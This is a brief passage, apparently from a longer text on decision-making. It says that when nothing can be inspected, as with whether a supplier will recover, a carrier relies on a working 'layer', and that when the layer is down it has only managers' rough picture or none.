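This doesn't work if there is no time to inspect anything, or if nobody can settle the question by looking, such as whether a supplier will recover next month. In those cases, the carrier should usually rely on the layer if it is working normally. When the layer is down, the carrier has either the managers' rough picture or no picture.
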